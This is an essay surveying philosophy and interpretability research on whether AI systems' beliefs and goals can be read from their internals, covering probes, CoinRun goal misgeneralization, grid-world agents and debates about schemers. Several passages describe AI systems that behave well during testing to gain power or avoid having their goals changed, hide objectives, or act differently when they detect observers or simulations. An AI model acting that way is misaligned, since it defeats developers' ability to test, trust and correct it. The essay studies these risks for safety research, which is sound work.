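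An experiment in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) suggests how far a network's connections can determine what its units represent. Lässig took networks that recognise handwritten digits, shuffled their ten output units, and tried to tell from the connections alone which unit stood for which digit. The method measured how similar each unit's incoming weights were to every other unit's, then compared the resulting pattern with the average pattern in five networks whose labels were known. It identified every unit correctly in networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. In ordinary networks it identified 38 per cent, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing.

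So the connections can determine a unit's place in a pattern, but the labels that linked the pattern to actual digits came from outside, through the five reference networks. With only two output units, the method did no better than chance, because the similarity between two units is the same in both directions. The result supports Chalmers's claim that a network contains structure for a narrow interpretation to describe, but it does not show that this structure alone makes a unit stand for the digit seven.

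### Starting from behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that probes are too crude to show that a language model believes anything. Researchers have trained probes to separate true sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", from false ones. An early probe failed when the sentences contained negations. Later ones did better, but a probe that sorts the sentences correctly might be detecting what experts widely believe rather than what the model treats as true, since the two coincide in the training examples.

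Even a perfect probe for what a model treats as true would not show whether the model believes it or only accepts it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Acceptance guides what she says and has to be fairly consistent, so it resembles belief in most of the ways that probes and interventions can test. But what someone accepts changes with what is at stake, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another.

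Friedman and Duede therefore propose starting with what they call ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis. They treat a language model as a participant in conversations and would vary its training and standing instructions, the kinds of request it receives, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. They borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, and scientists had studied how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. The scientists realised that prey produces much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. Experiments with narrower signals then led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

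The example supports starting with behaviour, but it gives less reason to set aside questions about inner states. Williams and colleagues likewise argue that careful studies of behaviour should guide the search for mechanisms. But Block's machine showed that behaviour alone may not reveal whether anything is thinking, and Friedman and Duede themselves mention that a system may behave differently when it detects an observer. Researchers could also apply Friedman and Duede's test inside a network by raising the stakes of a question while keeping the evidence the same, and checking whether the probe's output changed along with the answer.

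### Whether there are attitudes to find

A more basic objection is that AI systems have no attitudes at all, perhaps because they lack consciousness or understanding. Cappelen and Dever give a version of this view to an imaginary sceptic, Alfred, who doesn't care whether a self-driving car *knows* that there is a pedestrian in the road, only that it changes course when its detector beeps. Their philosopher replies that we could talk about human drivers in the same way, but would lose something by doing so. Cappelen and Dever admit that this doesn't refute Alfred, but he then needs a reason for treating the two cases differently.

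Chalmers avoids the dispute by redefining the attitudes. A thermostat has no mind, but in a sense it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. He suggests that researchers look for "generalized" attitudes of this kind, such as models, probabilities and goals, and leave to a separate inquiry whether any of these are real beliefs and desires. This policy is sensible for predicting what a system will do, and it makes Alfred's doubts about machine minds largely irrelevant.

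But it doesn't make the problem of content any easier. The thermostat's state could represent the temperature of the room or only the bend in the metal strip that operates the switch, just as Kate's state could be about a horse or about the pattern on her retinas. Nobody needs to decide this for a thermostat, but for a system that runs a nuclear power station, it would matter whether an inner state meant that the reactor was cool or that the gauge showed it was cool, because the gauge might break.

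## Reading goals from the internals of AI systems (2019 to 2026)

A log of what a system takes to be true would leave out what it is trying to bring about. Two chess programs could represent the same board and predict the same result for every move, even if one plays to win and the other, built to encourage beginners, plays to lose narrowly. Goals are more urgent for people who worry about AI safety, because a capable system with bad goals could have a reason to hide them. Evan Hubinger and others described this possibility in 2019. If a system understood that researchers were testing it, it might behave well in order to be released or to stop them from changing its goals. Its good behaviour would then be poor evidence of what it would do later.

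### Why behaviour may not be enough

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Suppose developers want to know whether an AI would take control of their computers if it could. They could test this directly by giving it the chance, but if it took control, they might not be able to try again. So they have to infer what it would do from how it behaves in situations where it can't do harm.

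We make such inferences about people all the time. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had one. The inference is harder with an AI. Developers may be unable to judge its behaviour even in a safe test, for example if they can't tell whether it is being honest about a subject they don't understand. They can't stage some situations, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer. As systems become more capable, fewer tests are safe. The system may also be working against its testers.

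Carlsmith distinguishes two abilities that would help. "Read access" to an AI's motivations would let developers find out what those motivations are without inferring them from behaviour, and "write access" would let developers set them. Read access doesn't guarantee write access, since developers might discover that a system was plotting against them and still not know how to make it stop. They would also have to work out what a system with those motivations would do in a new situation.

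He thinks reading only the system's reasoning and its picture of the world would help a great deal. A system that behaves well now to gain power later has to predict that good behaviour will bring it power. That prediction is a belief, so it could appear in the sort of log Chalmers proposed, even if nobody knew how to recognise a goal.

Carlsmith sees value in studying behaviour. Most of what we know about other people's motives comes from what they do, and researchers can test an AI in far more situations than any psychologist could arrange for a person. He expects the best approaches to combine behavioural evidence with evidence from the AI's internals.

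### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of a system that learned the wrong goal is an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. On the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

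The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as before. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. That agent ran past the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind it.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. Their definition has two parts. The agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its behaviour there must be more probable on the assumption that it is pursuing some goal than on the assumption that it is a mechanism without one. To work out which goal, they use Bayes's rule:

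*P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)*

Suppose we begin 80 per cent confident that the agent is after the coin and 20 per cent confident that it is after the end of the level. On the training levels, both goals lead to the same runs, so we could watch thousands of them and still be 80 per cent confident. Then we move the coin, and the agent runs past it. If the probability of such a run is 0.02 for an agent after the coin and 0.9 for one after the end, our confidence in the coin falls to about 8 per cent. Lewis's interpreter would reason about Karl in much the same way. Like the interpreter, we need a list of possible goals, and some idea of how likely each one is, before we can learn anything from the behaviour.

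This is the disjunction problem in a new setting. Training rewarded going to the coin and going to the end equally, just as a frog surrounded by flies gets fed whether it aims at flies or at specks. But philosophers could only imagine the frog's ancestors living among specks that were not flies, whereas the researchers could move the coin and change the training. Agents went for the coin much more often when only 2 per cent of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level found coins anywhere.

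Moving the coin ruled out the coin as the agent's goal, but the agent might have been heading right or heading for a tall wall. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured "right". In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. This suggests that it had learned to look for the colour and not the shape, though such tests can only distinguish between goals that researchers have thought of.

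Examining the coin agent's network made its goal less clear. The network has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. The researchers found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned a direction, to the right, while the critic had learned a location. We can call the actor's substitute the agent's goal because the actor produces the moves, but then we are using behaviour to decide which inner state counts as the goal.

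### Taking the goal from the training

The agent's goal was the right-hand end of the level if we judge by its behaviour, but it may have been something else if we judge by its history. The agent learned to run right because that led to the coin, and only the coin ever brought a reward. A theory like Dretske's, on which a desire is for the result that strengthens the behaviour, seems to imply that the agent wanted the coin all along and was bad at getting it. Philosophers faced the same choice between behaviour and history with the rat that never tired of saccharin.

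Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) develops Dretske's approach for machines. Dretske held that a system acts when it has learned to produce an output in response to an inner state because that state indicates something in its surroundings. Butlin objects that this would count AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, as an agent. AlexNet has learned to output "panda" when in a state that indicates pandas, but it isn't pursuing anything. Its output for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

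Reinforcement learning makes this possible. In one common method, the system keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After acting, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the following error:

*reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (old estimate)*

The factor γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a system values opening a door at 2. Opening it earns no immediate reward but leads to a room where the best action is worth 10. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + (0.9 × 10) − 2 = 7. The system therefore raises its estimate and becomes more likely to open the door because of where it leads. Butlin holds that a system has goals only if a learning process sensitive to such consequences has shaped its behaviour. By this standard, a language model that has learned only to predict the next word has no goals.

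If Butlin's account is right, someone could examine every weight in a network and still not know whether it had goals. He considers a network trained on labelled examples to copy everything a reinforcement learner does. He denies that the copy is an agent, because it has the wrong history, and he accepts the similar verdict on Swampman. But if the reinforcement learner would take control of its developers' computers, so would the copy, and the developers would want a warning about both. A notion of goal that applies to both is more useful for predicting what a system will do.

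### Looking for a goal with a probe

To train a probe for whether a chest contains a key, researchers need many examples for which they already know the answer, but they have no independent record of a system's goals. They know what they rewarded and what instructions they gave, yet the coin agent learned something other than what its training rewarded. They could label the examples by watching the system's behavior, but they would mislabel a system that behaved well in order to deceive them, and the probe would learn to repeat the error.

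A lasting goal is also hard to detect with a probe. A network's representation of an Othello board changes with every move, so a probe can learn which activations go with which position. If a system has the same goal in every recording, a probe cannot distinguish that goal from anything else that stays the same.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

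The experiment is weaker evidence than that, because sorting points into two groups is not a goal in Butlin's sense, and because the probes read raw weights, whereas most researchers probe activations. One could also have identified a network's task by checking which task's examples it sorted correctly. So the weights did determine which task the network had learned, even though the probes could not extract this from them.

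In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system whose intended goal they knew. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to reach a marked goal square on a grid. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open spaces to mazes. The model made the best available move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on the largest. It did about equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid.

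They then recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason in words, and trained probes to predict what was on each square. A probe with one hidden layer was right about 70 per cent of the time, and 75.7 per cent at best, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. It labelled the goal square correctly 83 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best single guess at the goal's position was on average less than two steps off. After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to recover, but a separate probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, up from 41.5 per cent before the reasoning.

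The researchers used the recovered maps to test whether the model's mistakes were reasonable given how it represented the grid. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But across all moves, the real grid predicted the model's behaviour slightly better than the recovered map did, so the map cannot be a very accurate record of that representation. The researchers got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, though this also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

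The probes found the location of the goal square. The model could have represented the same location if it had been instructed to avoid the square. Finding the goal itself would require identifying a difference in activations between a model told to reach the square and one told to avoid it, then checking that altering this difference reversed the model's moves. The study made a limited start on such interventions. The researchers substituted activations from grids where the goal or the model was somewhere else, but this changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once.

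The study's experiments with keys test the model's goals more directly. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its inefficient moves took it closer to the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with a key on it about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. Its behaviour could reflect a weak second goal of collecting keys, or only a habit of moving towards them. The grid experiments do not show which, and the same question arises about a rat that keeps pressing a lever after it has lost interest in the food.

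Nobody had given the model in these grids a reason to conceal anything. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others audited a model that had been trained to have a hidden objective, which is closer to the case that worries safety researchers. Such an audit provides a known answer to check the auditors' conclusions against, which is usually missing. But that answer describes the goal the training was meant to instil, so it may be wrong if the training instilled a different one, as happened with the coin agent. A goal deliberately put into a model may also be easier to describe, and so easier to find, than one that arose by accident.

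### Whether there is a goal to find

Looking for an AI's goal assumes that it has one. Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this assumption in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which answers an argument by Carlsmith. Carlsmith suggested that training might well produce a schemer, a system that behaves well in training as a means to power, because a great many goals would lead a system to do this and only a few would lead it to behave well for other reasons. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though nearly all the functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong answers to the rest.

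They then argue that counting goals makes sense only for someone who accepts goal realism, the view that a system's goals are inner causes of its behaviour. They describe the realist as picturing a slot that holds the goal and an engine that pursues whatever is in it. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a system learns many habits, each triggered by different situations, and that we talk about its goal to summarize the resulting behaviour.

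They argue that training is unlikely to produce a separate slot, because a network usually does better when its designers train all of it for one job than when they assemble it from reusable parts. They also argue that even if a system had an inner objective, that objective might not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With more plans to choose from, it would probably find odd ones that happened to score well, such as having the staff clean the operating room endlessly and never operate, and would not start blackmailing the hospital's administrators.

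Belrose and Pope base their philosophical argument on the dispute between Fodor and Rosenberg over natural selection. They think people who fear misaligned AI make Fodor's mistake of assuming there must be a fact about exactly what a frog aims at. They agree with Rosenberg that there are no goals with precise contents for evolution or training to get right. In their view, evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations those systems are likely to meet.

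One commenter objected that training covers only the situations that arise during it. The coin agent behaved perfectly in all of those. Rosenberg's view may remove the question of what a frog is really aiming at, but we can't use it to predict what the frog will do in a field full of specks that are not flies. The developers of an AI need to know how their system will behave in situations that training did not cover, whether or not its goal has a precise content.

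Carlsmith replied with the example of a person who buys a plane ticket to New York because she wants to go there. She has in mind both the goal and how the ticket will help her achieve it. An account that treats her goal as only a summary of her behaviour seems to leave this out. He granted that scheming would be much stranger to expect of AI systems if they had goals only in a thinner sense. Another commenter thought that Belrose and Pope were probably right about language models and wrong about people. He added that a reductionist could identify goals with inner mechanisms instead of with behaviour, and that evolution had shaped whole organisms and still produced separate organs.

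Belrose and Pope had partly anticipated the point about mechanisms. They hold that goals supervene on behaviour, meaning that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation. They argue that a change of goal that made no difference in any situation would have no practical consequences. That is reasonable, but some possible situations are too dangerous to test. If two systems would behave differently only when they had a chance to seize power, we could not tell them apart by the behaviour we can safely observe, but we might be able to by examining their internals. A goal reductionist therefore has as much reason as a realist to look inside, though she should be prepared to find many separate habits and no single component that stores a goal.

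Other commenters pointed out that one can expect AI systems to pursue goals, including bad ones, without being a goal realist. Belrose answered that the attack on realism was "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still accepted the counting argument. Belrose added that the essay did not rule out goals being a good way to describe some AIs. On that reading, the dispute is much more about how training is likely to turn out than about what goals are.

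### Whether anyone can measure it

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. They mainly criticise a 2024 definition by MacDermott and others, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a maze with some cheese. If the mouse heads for the cheese, it may want this piece, any cheese, cheese today, or just to stop being hungry. We can always add a detail to the description of a goal and get another goal that fits what the mouse did.

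They also argue that a goal need not be entirely inside the system. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case no probe would find a representation of cheese in its brain. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness capture how well some model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself.

The point about added details is correct, and it is another form of the disjunction problem. Some questions about goals still have factual answers. There may be no answer to whether the coin agent was trying to reach the right-hand end or to reach it by a fairly quick route, but moving the coin shows that it was not trying to reach the coin. Dennett would add that how well a description predicts a system's behaviour is itself a fact about the system.

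Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful, but they would rather watch AI systems interact in realistic simulations, without trying to say what the systems' goals are. This avoids the problem of describing goals. However, a system that can recognise a simulation could behave differently in it, and that same difficulty made people want to read goals from a system's internals.

### How far the parallel with psychosemantics goes

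Researchers who look for an AI's goals share two problems with the philosophers who looked for the contents of thoughts. First, several goals fit the evidence, and each new test rules out only some of them. Second, researchers need a theory of content, even if they never state one. The coin agent's goal, for example, depends on whether we judge it by its training, its behaviour or its critic, and more experiments will not show which standard is right.

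AI researchers have much better means, however. Nobody could rerun the evolution of frogs with a few specks of dirt among the flies, but researchers did something close to this when they changed 2 per cent of the coin agent's training levels. They can also copy a system, run the copies in thousands of situations, and alter one part at a time.

Safety researchers also want something different from a theory than Fodor did. He banned mental and semantic words from condition C, but a safety researcher can use them freely. If a probe trained on people's judgments of what counts as deception gave reliable warnings, it would not matter that those judgments have content too. The circularity that ruined behaviourist definitions of belief is harmless here. However, Fodor could have been satisfied with a true theory that nobody could apply to an actual brain, while a safety researcher needs results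 about a particular network before its developers release it.

Dualists and physicalists agree that an artificial network is a physical system whose weights and inputs produce its outputs by arithmetic, so dualism is not at issue. A dualist may deny that the network has real goals but can still ask what it will do. If researchers cannot read the goals of AI systems, the practical consequence is that developers will have to trust what they see in tests.

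An AI's goals could supervene on physical facts and researchers could still be unable to work out what the goals are. Some of the relevant facts may lie outside the network, in its training, as Butlin thinks. A goal may also be spread so widely through the network that no small group of activations represents it. Carlsmith adds that systems more intelligent than people may use concepts that people cannot understand, in which case researchers could find the goal and not recognise it.

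People can also measure something without knowing what it is. They used thermometers long before they knew that heat was the motion of molecules. They could check thermometers against each other and against melting ice and boiling water, each of which they had reason to think was always at the same temperature. Researchers would similarly need to check a probe for goals against systems whose goals they already know. They can find out the goal of an agent as simple as the one in CoinRun by moving the coin. It is much less clear how they could find out the goal of a system that can tell when someone has moved the coin to test it.
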